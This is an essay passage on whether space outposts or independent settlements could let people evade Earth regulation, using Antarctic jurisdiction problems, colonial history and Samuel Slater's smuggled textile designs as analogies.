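The haven claim is weak for an outpost supplied from Earth, because everyone there is a citizen of some country, expects to go home, and depends on the next ship. Research stations in Antarctica provide evidence of how law works in such places. In May 2000 Rodney Marks, an Australian astrophysicist, died suddenly at the American station at the South Pole. Winter kept planes away until October, when a flight took his body to New Zealand and an autopsy found methanol poisoning. New Zealand police investigated for years and complained that American organizations had not given them all the information they wanted. No one established how Marks came to swallow the methanol.

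New Zealand had jurisdiction, but distance and reluctant witnesses hindered its investigation. The same could happen at an outpost on Mars, where investigators might wait more than two years for a flight. A company could finish a forbidden experiment in that time and face punishment only afterward. It could do the same in orbit for much less money, so avoiding regulation would be a poor reason on its own to go to Mars. A settlement on the Moon might remain an outpost for longer than one on Mars, because the Moon has very little of the carbon and nitrogen that farming requires.

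A partly self-sufficient town would be a more plausible haven. Its residents might grow their food, repair most of their machines and elect their own officials. The home government's law would still apply, but the local officials would have to enforce it against their neighbors. The town could probably shelter hazardous biological work. It could also run a prohibited AI model on chips imported for ordinary purposes, but it could not build a large new data center without help from Earth. The legal rules for such a town are reasonably clear, but the rest is conjecture because the engineering models are untested and nobody knows how settlers would behave.

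An independent community would no longer need anything from Earth that a government could withhold. If it declared itself a state, it would not be a party to the Outer Space Treaty unless it chose to join, and most of its people might have no other nationality. Governments on Earth could then offer it trade or threaten force, but could not give it orders. The community might still ban dangerous work, since an accident could destroy its only habitat.

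History is only a loose guide to when that might happen. The reviewer in The New Atlantis notes that English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and suggests doubling or tripling that for Mars, to 300 to 450 years. Bayesian Investor finds it reassuring that Britain fought its former North American colonies for only about 11 years in the past four centuries.

But peaceful relations would not necessarily preserve restrictions on technology. Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled textile workers to protect its industry. In 1789, six years after Britain recognized American independence, a mill supervisor named Samuel Slater memorized the designs and sailed for New York in disguise. By the end of 1790, he had cotton-spinning machines running in Rhode Island, where British law no longer applied.
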